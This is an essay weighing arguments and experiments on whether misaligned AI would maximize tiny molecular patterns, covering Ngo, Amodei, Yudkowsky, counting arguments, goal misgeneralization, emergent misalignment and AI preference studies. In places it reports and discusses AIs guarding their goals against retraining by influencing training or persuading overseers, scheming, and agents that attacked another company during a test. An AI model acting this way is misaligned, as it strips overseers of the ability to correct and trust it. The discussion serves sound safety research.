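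Utilitarians are his clearest human example. They start with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare. They then regard honesty and kindness as means of increasing it. This changes little in everyday life, but in an unusual case a utilitarian may do something most people find appalling.

Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo arranges their answers by how much each gives up for simplicity. Objective list theories say that welfare consists of several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and someone has to specify every one. Preference theories need only a definition of preferences, but they give pointless preferences the same weight as sensible ones. Hedonic utilitarians value only pleasure. The most extreme don't mind whether the pleasure occurs in human minds, and talk of filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged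 to produce the most pleasure possible. Ngo says that if science ever identifies the smallest brain circuit that feels pleasure, hedonic utilitarianism will essentially be squiggle maximization with that circuit as the squiggle.

The comparison is a reason to think an intelligent being could end up wanting one tiny thing everywhere, since some intelligent people have talked themselves into wanting roughly that. Ngo adds that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. He gives no figures, and education may explain much of the correlation. In the discussion of *Value systematization*, one commenter pointed to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that the habit of justifying all morality in terms of harm is strongest among educated Westerners. Ngo had warned against reading too much into moral philosophy, because people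 feel little need to systematize their other preferences, such as their taste in food.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, remarks that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since its sole aim is to cover the universe with one highly optimized pattern. People who fear misaligned AI also worry about AIs that want to cure cancer, or that have a muddle of goals left over from training. But he says the AIs imagined in discussions influenced by Yudkowsky keep turning out rather utilitarian.

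Carlsmith argues that, given enough power, a utilitarian would in theory kill everyone just as the machine would, because the atoms in human bodies could be put to better use as hedonium. It makes no difference to the victims which pattern replaces them. He therefore separates the fear that AIs will kill people from the fear that they will use the future for something worthless. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this odd, but by ordinary liberal standards they have nothing to complain about.

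The sect is safe to live beside because of what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He reports Yudkowsky's view that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear in AIs by default, and he responds "maybe so". If Ngo's premises are right, niceness is at risk even in a machine that starts out with some, because it concerns how agents treat each other and nobody can score it one cubic nanometre at a time. If they are wrong, a machine could prefer strange patterns and still leave people alone.

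### Whether compressing beliefs compresses goals

Ngo's first follow-up essay begins with a trade-off between short descriptions and ones that are quick to use. In theory, someone could deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particles and forces, but that would be far too slow for checking whether two liquids are safe to mix. People and language models both store huge numbers of facts for quick use, and Ngo expects superintelligences to do so too. A mind that learns a compressed theory and keeps the old facts needs more storage than before, so he concedes that his first premise, as originally stated, is much less plausible.

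Ngo replaces the claim about compression with one about organization. For example, a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution could forget many of the facts and work them out again, but would be foolish to do so. The theory organizes the facts, with general principles at the top and particular cases below, and helps the ranger predict how an unfamiliar animal will behave. Ngo calls this property systematicity and thinks that greater intelligence creates pressure toward it, though he says nobody can yet justify this rigorously. The revised premise is more plausible but gives less support to the argument for squiggle maximizers, because an AI could organize its values under one principle and still keep them all.

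The pressure to simplify might also not apply to goals. Unlike beliefs, goals don't have to match reality, so an AI with an elegant theory of physics could still want something messy. Ngo replies that goals and beliefs are hard to separate, because wanting Y as a means to X is much the same as believing that Y would be good for X. He also thinks that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently, especially if it is powerful enough to bring about situations that its old categories don't cover. If it decides each of those cases arbitrarily, its goals become hugely complicated, and if it looks for a principle instead, it has begun to systematize them.

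A commenter on *Value systematization* thought that this left out the agent's own point of view. The commenter questioned why an agent that values three things would start to care about a fourth instead, just because it noticed that the fourth would generate all three. The agent might use the fourth as a shortcut, while checking now and then that it still served the original three. The commenter imagined an agent that wants one particular gear to turn once a minute. Discovering what the gear does in a vast machine would give the agent no reason to want a different speed.

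Ngo replied that most values are less clear than that. Someone who follows several moral rules has no procedure for cases in which they clash, and may not even be sure what counts as lying. They could benefit from a simpler principle. Both this and the commenter's point about the gear seem right. Together they suggest that the pressure to simplify acts on goals that are vague or in conflict, and weakens once the agent knows what it wants in every case that matters. An agent could reach that point long before its goal is as simple as a squiggle.

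Readers of the later essays raised the further problem that a goal's description can get shorter while the goal stays the same. One asked Ngo to consider a simple AI that must pick a number from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If the AI becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, it can state the same goal in two words.

Ngo answered with the example of someone who believes that the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once this person learns that the Earth isn't flat, the old goal is very hard to state, because defining the edge requires imagining a world with different physics and faked photographs from space. Adopting a similar goal, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles, is much easier. These are different goals, and several old goals may turn into the same new one. The number case and the flat Earth case are both possible,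 so compression can change a goal when new knowledge invalidates one of its concepts, but needn't do so otherwise.

Another reader doubted that intelligence simplifies goals overall. A person is smarter than a dog, and a dog is smarter than a single-celled paramecium, yet the person seems to have the most complicated goals of the three. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. He may represent any given idea more compactly than they do, but he has many more ideas.

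### Simple in physics or simple to the agent

Ngo argues in *Value systematization* that a value is simple if it is easy to state in concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. This differs from the simplicity of a squiggle, which consists of few atoms. A superintelligence will need concepts at many scales, because it can't run an economy or outwit the people in it by thinking only about molecules. Ngo therefore suggests that "maximizing power" or "maximizing intelligence" could be fairly simple even for a superintelligence, and that "maximizing human flourishing" might not be much more complex. All three goals are also much closer than squiggles to anything the superintelligence's developers would have rewarded.

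This undercuts the second premise of Ngo's 2024 essay, where he calls sums over tiny volumes simple because the agent can evaluate each part alone. An AI that has already learned a rich concept of human flourishing doesn't need to rebuild it to want it, any more than a person needs to recite the rules of chess to want to win. To want a certain molecule, the AI still has to specify which one. Flourishing may be much harder to measure than a pile of molecules, but Ngo gives no argument that training favours goals that are easy to measure over goals that are easy to refer to.

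A simple value may also require complicated plans, a problem that *Value systematization* leaves unresolved. Someone who cares only about total welfare has to work out how every promise, law and medicine affects it, whereas someone who values keeping promises can just keep them. Simplifying a system's values could therefore make the whole system more complicated. Ngo concludes that the argument needs a better notion of simplicity.

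One reader of the 2024 essay thought an advanced agent might not have goals about physical arrangements. If it regards itself as an abstract algorithm that happens to run on certain chips, it might care instead about what other algorithms do or about the properties of mathematical structures. It would then fill space with computers whose shape mattered only for efficiency.

### Machines that protect the goals they have

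The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that an AI with a complicated set of values has the same reason not to become a squiggle maximizer as a paperclip maximizer has not to start valuing staples. An early AI that cares about honesty, curiosity and its users' approval would find a universe of squiggles alien and undesirable. In his first follow-up, Ngo argues that AIs would even give up some intelligence to keep their present goals, if necessary. Developers might also intervene by inspecting the system's internal workings or testing it with inputs designed to make it misbehave. He thinks that could well succeed but shouldn't be relied on, whereas an AI's own interest in keeping its goals does not weaken as it becomes more capable.

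He also expects early AIs to hold on to their values more firmly than people do. Human brains work with limited space and little data, so they benefit from simplicity, while artificial networks are less constrained.

But no agent could keep all its goals fixed. In *Coalitional agency*, the last of the three essays, Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is for their soul to go to heaven, and who later concludes that there are no souls. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps to avoiding torture while alive. Otherwise, they would have to base every decision on elaborate guesses about what would follow if heaven existed after all.

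He therefore pictures an agent's goals as parties in a negotiation. Each tries to protect itself, and one aims to make the whole set more systematic. The agent's final goals depend on how strong each party was and what it secured early on. Ngo compares this to how his childhood goals still influence him, although he now knows much more. In this picture, squiggle maximization is a limiting case that occurs only if the systematizing goal can overrule all the others.

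Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague, and two of its assumptions seem doubtful. The first is that an AI could protect its goals from gradient descent, which it could do only if it had some influence over its own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge. The second is that a smarter later version would honour bargains made by an earlier, more ignorant one, and it is unclear why it would. Ngo hopes that agents would see the value of keeping their past selves' promises, since a version that breaks its predecessor's promises can expect its successors to break its own.

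Even if he is right, the objection mainly counts against squiggles, as he says, and much less against other bad goals. An AI that protects its values will also protect any mistakes that training has left in them.

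## The argument that training leaves other kinds of motive

If an AI protects whatever values training gives it, the kind of values it gets matters a great deal. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that they will mostly be humanlike. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he objects to one theory of how the catastrophe would come about.

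### Motives that come from human writing

According to the theory, developers train an AI on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general and eventually takes control from people. Amodei thinks the theory's supporters mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his view, they tacitly assume that AIs must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which they pursue in a "clean, consequentialist manner". A consequentialist agent chooses its actions purely for their expected results.

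Amodei contrasts this with how companies train language models, the kind of AI behind Claude. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, including what characters in novels will say, so it learns to imitate people with many different motives. Amodei calls these imitated characters personas. In post-training, developers reward the kinds of answer they want. He thinks this mostly selects among the personas the model already has rather than giving it a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

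Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes the same process. It compares a language model to an actor or author with a huge repertoire of characters, one of which is the assistant that users talk to. Post-training makes that character more knowledgeable and helpful, but it stays humanlike. Amodei presents this as what researchers believe, and a footnote calls the broader idea behind it a hypothesis that Anthropic is still testing.

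If the hypothesis is right, squiggles become much less likely. In Yudkowsky's story, the goal arises by accident in training, but in Amodei's account the candidates are motives that people have written about. These include ambition, loyalty and a wish for approval, but rarely a desire for one particular molecule.

People have written a lot about AIs that want paperclips, however. In one test, researchers at Anthropic wrote the opening words of Claude's reasoning so that it referred to a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of manufacturing paperclips in large quantities. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had drawn on typical AI characters from pre-training. The company found it "extremely implausible" that post-training had encouraged the goal. One reader replied that Anthropic had to choose between two claims. Either a little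 post-training can call up a character with rich goals of its own, or post-training encourages only things very similar to the training examples. If it can call up a whole character, that character may have some goals the developers never wanted.

Amodei accepts that this could go badly. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for driving animals to extinction. It might conclude that it is inside a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, like someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the power could bring. He considers misalignment a real risk, but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He adds in a footnote that dropping the old theory's assumptions should make people less worried about its specific story and more worried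 about behaviour nobody has foreseen.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* is more optimistic, arguing that large models seem to pick up strong tendencies toward ordinary human standards as they become competent. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, never considers whether converting the solar system is a bad idea, because it lacks or ignores the kind of reasoning that would raise the question.

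### One goal or a hundred

Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer isn't "monomaniacally" focused on paperclips at all. People discuss a machine that wants one thing because it is easier to explain. A machine with three wants might score outcomes by

*U* = 2*p* + 3*s* + 1000*k*

where *p* is the number of paperclips, *s* the number of staples and *k* the number of giant mechanical clocks. He imagines a hundred further terms, each levelling off at its own rate. The machine still has a use for all the matter and energy it can get, and people still don't appear in the formula. He compares his critics to conspiracy theorists who see a calculation of what aircraft fuel does to a skyscraper and complain that it ignores relativity. The simpler calculation gives the same answer.

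He also applies the accusation to humans. A creature that cared only about sorting dust specks into heaps with a prime number of specks could never persuade us to care about that. It could call us monomaniacs for sticking to our human concerns, however many we have.

Yudkowsky distinguishes how many things a machine wants from whether any of them is worth having. His argument requires only that none of them is "galaxies full of fun-having sentient beings who care about each other". He thinks the chance that a hundred uncontrolled terms include one for this is practically zero, as it is for a single term.

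That depends on the chance for each term. If each has an independent chance *q* of being about something worthwhile, the chance that at least one of a hundred is worthwhile is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰

If *q* is one in a trillion, the probability is about one in ten billion, and Yudkowsky is right that the number of terms hardly matters. If *q* is 1 per cent, the probability rises to 63 per cent. Amodei's account of inherited motives is in effect a reason to think *q* is not tiny.

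Yudkowsky answers this too, with an analogy. Monkeys typing at random have practically no chance of producing Shakespeare. If their letters follow the statistics of three-letter sequences in English, the chance is vastly better but still practically nil. In the same way, training on human text could make human values much more likely without making them likely. The logic is sound, but three-letter sequences capture very little of English, whereas current language models write it fluently and can recite speeches from *Hamlet*. This doesn't show that models inherit human values, since a model could write well about kindness without being moved by it. But it does make the analogy a poor guide to how much training on human text can do.

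An AI with mixed motives can still be dangerous. Ngo's argument requires only that some of its goals be tiling goals, which it can keep satisfying by filling more space with copies of something. Yudkowsky made a similar point in an earlier Twitter thread. He argued that if a utility function has a hundred pieces, at least one will probably always gain a little from using a little more energy, and that this is enough to make the machine want all of the Sun's output.

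According to the same thread, the Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so the machine would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and argues that a rich agent will not give up even a trifle for something it doesn't care about. But the figure supports the other side if the machine has even a slight concern for people. Suppose its score is the fraction of sunlight it uses for squiggles, plus *w* if people keep theirs. Ignoring the Earth's own materials and any threat people pose, it then scores higher by sparing us whenever *w* is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a machine could take nearly everything else in the solar system and still leave us alive. Yudkowsky agrees that caring about humanity is the key step, but denies that developers know how to make a machine care.

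### Whether Amodei misdescribed his opponents

Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's description a clear strawman in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his detailed review of the essay. MIRI cited the essay as an example of a common misconception and quoted Yudkowsky's reply. Harlan Stewart complained that Amodei doesn't say which critics he means, so he can always deny having misrepresented any particular one.

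The record supports them on the number of goals, since Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in 2024 that an AI's goals might be more complicated than ours. But Amodei didn't invent the idea of an AI with a single goal, which goes back to the machine Bostrom described in 2003.

A LessWrong commenter defended Amodei by arguing that a machine with many goals usually still behaves single-mindedly. In the formula with paperclips, staples and clocks, if the smallest possible paperclip or staple has 100 atoms and the smallest possible clock has a million, a paperclip earns 0.02 points per atom, a staple 0.03 and a clock 0.001, so the machine turns everything into staples. If the terms level off at different rates, the machine soon gets nearly all the points it can from most of them, and it puts almost all the remaining matter into whichever levels off most slowly. The commenter thought Amodei's real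 mistake was to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, since people had argued for it carefully.

Mowshowitz himself writes that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal. If so, Amodei described the machine's behaviour fairly well, and his critics should object mainly to the word "assumption". But a machine would keep making several things if the terms in its goal all had diminishing returns of the same kind, like the square roots in the earlier example.

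These replies don't answer the other half of Amodei's charge, that the old theory assumes consequentialist agents. In a discussion of his essay, one commenter imagined two programming agents. The first looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and notices that taking over the world is an option. The second has been shaped by training to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world without being moved by it, as most people can. The commenter thought today's language models were mainly like the second agent and might stay that way.

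An opponent answered that reasoning from consequences is so effective that it doesn't matter whether some AIs manage without it. If someone builds a powerful system that doesn't reason this way, someone else could still build a stronger one that does. Mowshowitz expects the complicated psychology of current models to disappear as they become more capable, which he says also happens to people who get good enough at something. The first commenter disagreed about human skill. According to research on expertise, experts often just see the right move, while novices try to work everything out from consequences. But the commenter conceded that nobody reaches the Moon without planning toward a goal.

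The commenter who defended Amodei's description still expects future AIs to be ruthless consequentialists, but agrees that current language models don't seem to be. The squiggle example depends on a strong form of consequentialism, because the machine has to rank whole futures of the universe and act on the ranking. An AI could plan a Moon landing without doing that. Mowshowitz is right that other kinds of agent may seek power too, since even a virtuous one might think it good to have more, but that doesn't make squiggles more likely.

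### How much counting can show

Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate for worthwhile goals resembles what critics call a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to training, the argument is that most goals fitting the training data are alien, so we should expect training to produce an alien one.

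Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith had discussed in a report on scheming (another name for deceptive alignment). In this version, there seem to be far more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal while a non-schemer must have benign motives. Belrose and Pope reply that we can't conclude anything from this count without knowing how training weights the possibilities. By the same reasoning, neural networks should overfit, meaning that they should fit their training examples but fail on new data, because the vast majority of functions that fit the examples give wrong answers elsewhere. In practice, networks often avoid overfitting.

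An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose 1,000 goals would produce equally good behaviour in training. One is the goal the developers intended, 9 are near misses that people would partly value, and 990 are alien. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of an alien one is 99%. Now suppose that training favours goals that are short to state, and that each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) in a goal's description halves its chance. If the intended goal takes 10 bits, each near miss 12 and each alien goal 20, the intended goal is 1,024 times as likely as any one alien goal, and each near miss is 256 times as likely. The three groups then have total weights of 1,024, 2,304 and 990, so the chance of an alien goal falls to about 23%.

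| Weighting | Intended goal | Near misses | Alien goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 goals equally likely | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Alien goals take 20 bits each | 24% | 53% | 23% |
| Alien goals take 12 bits each | 0.4% | 0.9% | 98.7% |
| Alien goals take 20 bits each, but there are a million of them | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Weighting can make alien goals unlikely even when they are a large majority of the possible goals, but the last row shows that a large enough majority makes them likely anyway. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish about a million goals, so that row is not far-fetched. Belrose and Pope are right that the count alone doesn't settle how likely alien goals are. But this doesn't show that alien goals are unlikely, because nobody knows the real weights or even how to list the possible goals.

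Other critics have been harsher. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of their essay, wrote a memo suggesting that the alignment field rests partly on confused ideas. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens the arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a working protein because so few of the possible amino acid sequences work. Training doesn't draw goals at random, just as evolution doesn't draw sequences at random. But natural selection favours proteins that work, whereas training favours good behaviour, which several different goals could produce, so the comparison doesn't show that training selects the right goal.

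Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and thought that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. Another commenter agreed that the strict argument, which treats all goals as equally likely, is very weak. A vaguer argument says only that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously. This seemed stronger to the commenter, but still weak evidence.

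Another reply argued that networks avoid overfitting today because people worked hard to find techniques that prevent it, and that anyone who predicted overfitting before those techniques existed would have been right to worry. It added that nobody has yet found equivalent techniques for scheming, so the success with overfitting should not reassure us.

Yudkowsky had earlier given a more general reason to treat goals differently from beliefs. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it won't correct a wrong goal if the AI does everything right in training, which it may. This difference is real, but it answers only part of the point about overfitting. Networks often handle new examples well even though training never corrected them on those examples. Something about the way networks learn favours functions that carry over to new cases, and it might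 also favour the intended goal.

There may also be fewer plausible goals than the count suggests. One reader mentioned a program that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The program had two obvious goals it could learn, getting the coin and going right, and the many others one could invent seem very unlikely. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, objects that their prediction of alien preferences relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. Data could test a theory of how training makes some goals more likely than others.

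### Why squiggles and not something else

Even if the counting argument works and we should expect an alien goal, it gives no reason to expect squiggles. Alien goals are very likely as a group because there are so many of them, which also makes any particular one very unlikely, including a preference for one molecule. This is the plainest objection to the example, and nobody has shown why a molecular pattern is more likely than any other unintended goal.

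The smallness argument helps here by grouping goals according to what a machine would build. Of the 990 alien goals in the invented example, perhaps 600 give a point for each object of some kind, however small the object is and however many already exist. Each goal might be about a different object, but a machine with any of them would end up making something tiny. "Some tiny pattern" therefore covers many more of the goals than "this molecule" does. The figure of 600 is invented, though, and the smallness argument gives no reason to think that the real share is 60 per cent rather than 6.

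The compression argument is supposed to fill this gap. If it is right, goals about tiny patterns need fewer bits, which has an effect like moving from the second row of the table to the third. But if a model can refer to kindness as briefly as Ngo thinks a superintelligence might refer to human flourishing, the same pressure to compress could favour humane goals.

Humanlike motives might not rule out tiny patterns either. Suppose an AI picks up a wish for approval from its training text and becomes a consequentialist that wants as many instances of approval as possible. Like a utilitarian who wants hedonium, it would fill space with copies of the smallest thing that its goal counts as an approving mind. Those copies would be squiggles unless they had experiences worth having.

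## What trained systems show about the goals they acquire

Researchers have trained many systems that pursued something their developers didn't intend, though nobody has trained a squiggle maximizer. Yudkowsky's story also requires that the unintended goal be simple and that the best way to meet it be a small physical pattern. Experiments give strong evidence that unintended goals arise and some evidence that they are simple. Evidence about physical patterns is scarce, and most of it comes from one 2026 study.

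### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

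The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct all along, so this is a real example of the failure illustrated by the imaginary robot that learned to reach green signs.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept moving to the right, past coins it could have taken.

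A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, because agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on its location until the researchers scattered it over quite a large area.

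These fixes work if the developers know which coincidence to break. In CoinRun the coincidence is obvious, because the coin is always on the right. Someone training an AI to be helpful may not know what else coincided with helpfulness in the training data.

The experiments also give some support to the idea that unintended goals are simple. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because the system achieves it more often. Running right seems easier to learn than finding a coin. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. When the agent didn't have to cross the red line first, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, suggesting that it had learned the colour rather than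 the shape.

But none of these goals is alien in the way a squiggle is. Each correlated with the reward in training, and anyone who looked at the training levels could see where it came from.

The closest thing to a pattern goal appeared in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was always short of keys. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

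This looks like a small version of the squiggle story, but the agent could not make more keys, so the game could not test whether it would have filled the maze with them. The agent had also learned to pursue keys because they were useful, not by some obscure accident.

It isn't clear that these agents have goals in the sense Yudkowsky's story requires. The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin, and the highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and there is no good reason to call either one the agent's real goal.

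Langosco and colleagues also say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network learns to run its own search for ways to achieve a goal. An agent can run to the right without such a search, out of something more like habit, whereas Yudkowsky's machine does search when it works out which molecule scores highest.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models further training (fine-tuning) to write insecure code without warning the user. They found that the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and called this emergent misalignment.

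In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of emergent misalignment. They first varied the learning schedule to test whether the bad behaviour was an accident of how the training went, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

The model's internal activity when it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. These results suggest that where a model goes wrong depends partly on what it had already learned in earlier training, which the narrow task brings out.

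Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training can change a system in ways nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for simple goals. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, meaning the same model does much worse on some questions than on others. This unevenness could still come from a single goal, but it fits at least as well with Amodei's claim that models pick up humanlike motives from their training text, since people have written at length about malice.

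### Consistent preferences, inconsistent failures

A machine that fills the universe with squiggles must pursue the same goal in every choice it makes. Two lines of research address whether models become more consistent in this way as they become more capable, and their findings seem at first to disagree.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether a language model's choices among many scenarios fit a single utility function, which assigns each scenario a score. No set of scores can describe the preferences of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The study found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, and it interprets this as a sign that models are forming value systems of their own.

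This supports the idea that capable AIs will behave somewhat like maximizers, but it doesn't show that they will maximize anything simple. If a model ranks 500 outcomes without contradicting itself, 500 scores will describe its preferences perfectly, but there may be no short rule that generates those scores. The researchers also chose the outcomes and described them in words, so a model could strongly prefer some pattern that nobody thought to list.

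*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at mistakes instead of preferences. It asks whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they are inconsistent, and it splits their error into two parts:

*Error* = *Bias*² + *Variance*

Bias is the tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance is the spread among repeated attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Their errors are equally large, but only the first model looks as if it is aiming at something other than 10. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

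The study builds on the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to act less as if they had a single goal. In an artificial test environment, variance came to make up most of the models' error as they grew. If that holds for real systems, the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than a determined pursuit of squiggles.

However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 67 per cent, even though the model has become more reliable in both respects. The measure would also fail to detect a deceptively aligned system that was still giving the right answers.

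The two findings can both be true, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose between two and still make erratic mistakes on difficult tasks. In at least one real incident, the misbehaviour looked purposeful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which had attacked another company during a test seemed driven mainly by curiosity about how the test's scorer worked.

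### The most facelike thing possible

None of this research tests the step in Yudkowsky's story where the machine searches for whatever scores highest on the function it has learned. A system can learn a concept well from ordinary examples and still give its top score to something bizarre. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, and Nate Soares disagreed about how much this matters, using human faces as their example.

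In the August 2022 AI Impacts essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace responds to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had suggested that a utility function that left out just one thing, such as boredom, might rank one perfect moment repeated forever as the best future. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when someone sets a component to zero, and that by the same reasoning human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face.

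Image generators don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces that she had not specially selected, and all of them looked like ordinary people. She compares a person who forgets boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory. A system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller mistakes, and she suspects that small mistakes about values would be tolerable. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

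Soares answered on Twitter with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted an AI can work out what a face is, but thought that asking it for the most facelike thing possible wouldn't produce anything very human.

In the argument that followed, people disagreed about what the most facelike image is. One commenter pointed out that if you set a face generator's random input numbers to zero, which gives the most typical face, the result is a normal person. Another replied that this is the wrong test. If you want a really good essay, you look for the one that scores highest on quality, and knowing which essay is most probable doesn't help. An AI that is trying to bring about good outcomes likewise needs a way of scoring them that still works when it searches hard for a high score.

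Grace's defenders replied that modern image systems produce good pictures by combining a score with a model of what real pictures look like. Both sides agreed that raising a score alone gives poor results, as in DeepDream, an older program that produced nightmarish pictures. The critics thought the combined method worked because it accepts a lower score to keep the picture typical. They doubted it would work for an AI planning something new, since a really good future might be very atypical.

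Another reader suspected that an image designed to excite a particular person's face-recognition circuits as much as possible would look horrible too. If so, a concept can work well on ordinary cases and still produce silly results when somebody searches for its extreme, so a strange maximum doesn't show that a system has learned the concept badly. The smiling-faces example requires only this and a machine that makes such a search and has the power to act on what it finds.

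### What language models prefer most

In 2026, *AI Wellbeing*, a Center for AI Safety project led by Richard Ren, ran something close to Soares's test on the preferences of language models. It measured which experiences the models prefer, then searched for inputs they would prefer to everything else.

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how the measurement works. The researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected answers from 56 models across many pairs of experiences. They then gave each experience an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, which reflects how variable the model's valuation of it is. On the usual version of this method, the probability that a model chooses A over B is

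*P*(A over B) = Φ( (*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²) )

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If A has an average score of 1, B has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses A about 76 per cent of the time.

A person could hold most of the ordinary preferences the model showed, and none of them is about a physical arrangement. According to the Center for AI Safety, conversations in which users shared good personal news scored 2.30, creative and intellectual work scored 1.32, and writing junk text for search engines scored −1.17. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored lowest, at −1.63.

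The researchers then used reinforcement learning to produce text that a model would prefer as strongly as possible. For one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the resulting text listed sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea. In contrived comparisons, models chose such text over saving a human life. That choice is alarming, but the text describes things that people value.

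However, the text may be cosy partly because of how the researchers set up the search. In *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, the blogger theposthumanist reports that the text had to describe something that could plausibly happen, and that the best text without this restriction "didn't look human at all". An opinion blog is weak evidence for such an important detail. If the report is right, the result resembles the argument about faces, in which results look human when they are close to what is familiar and strange when they are further away.

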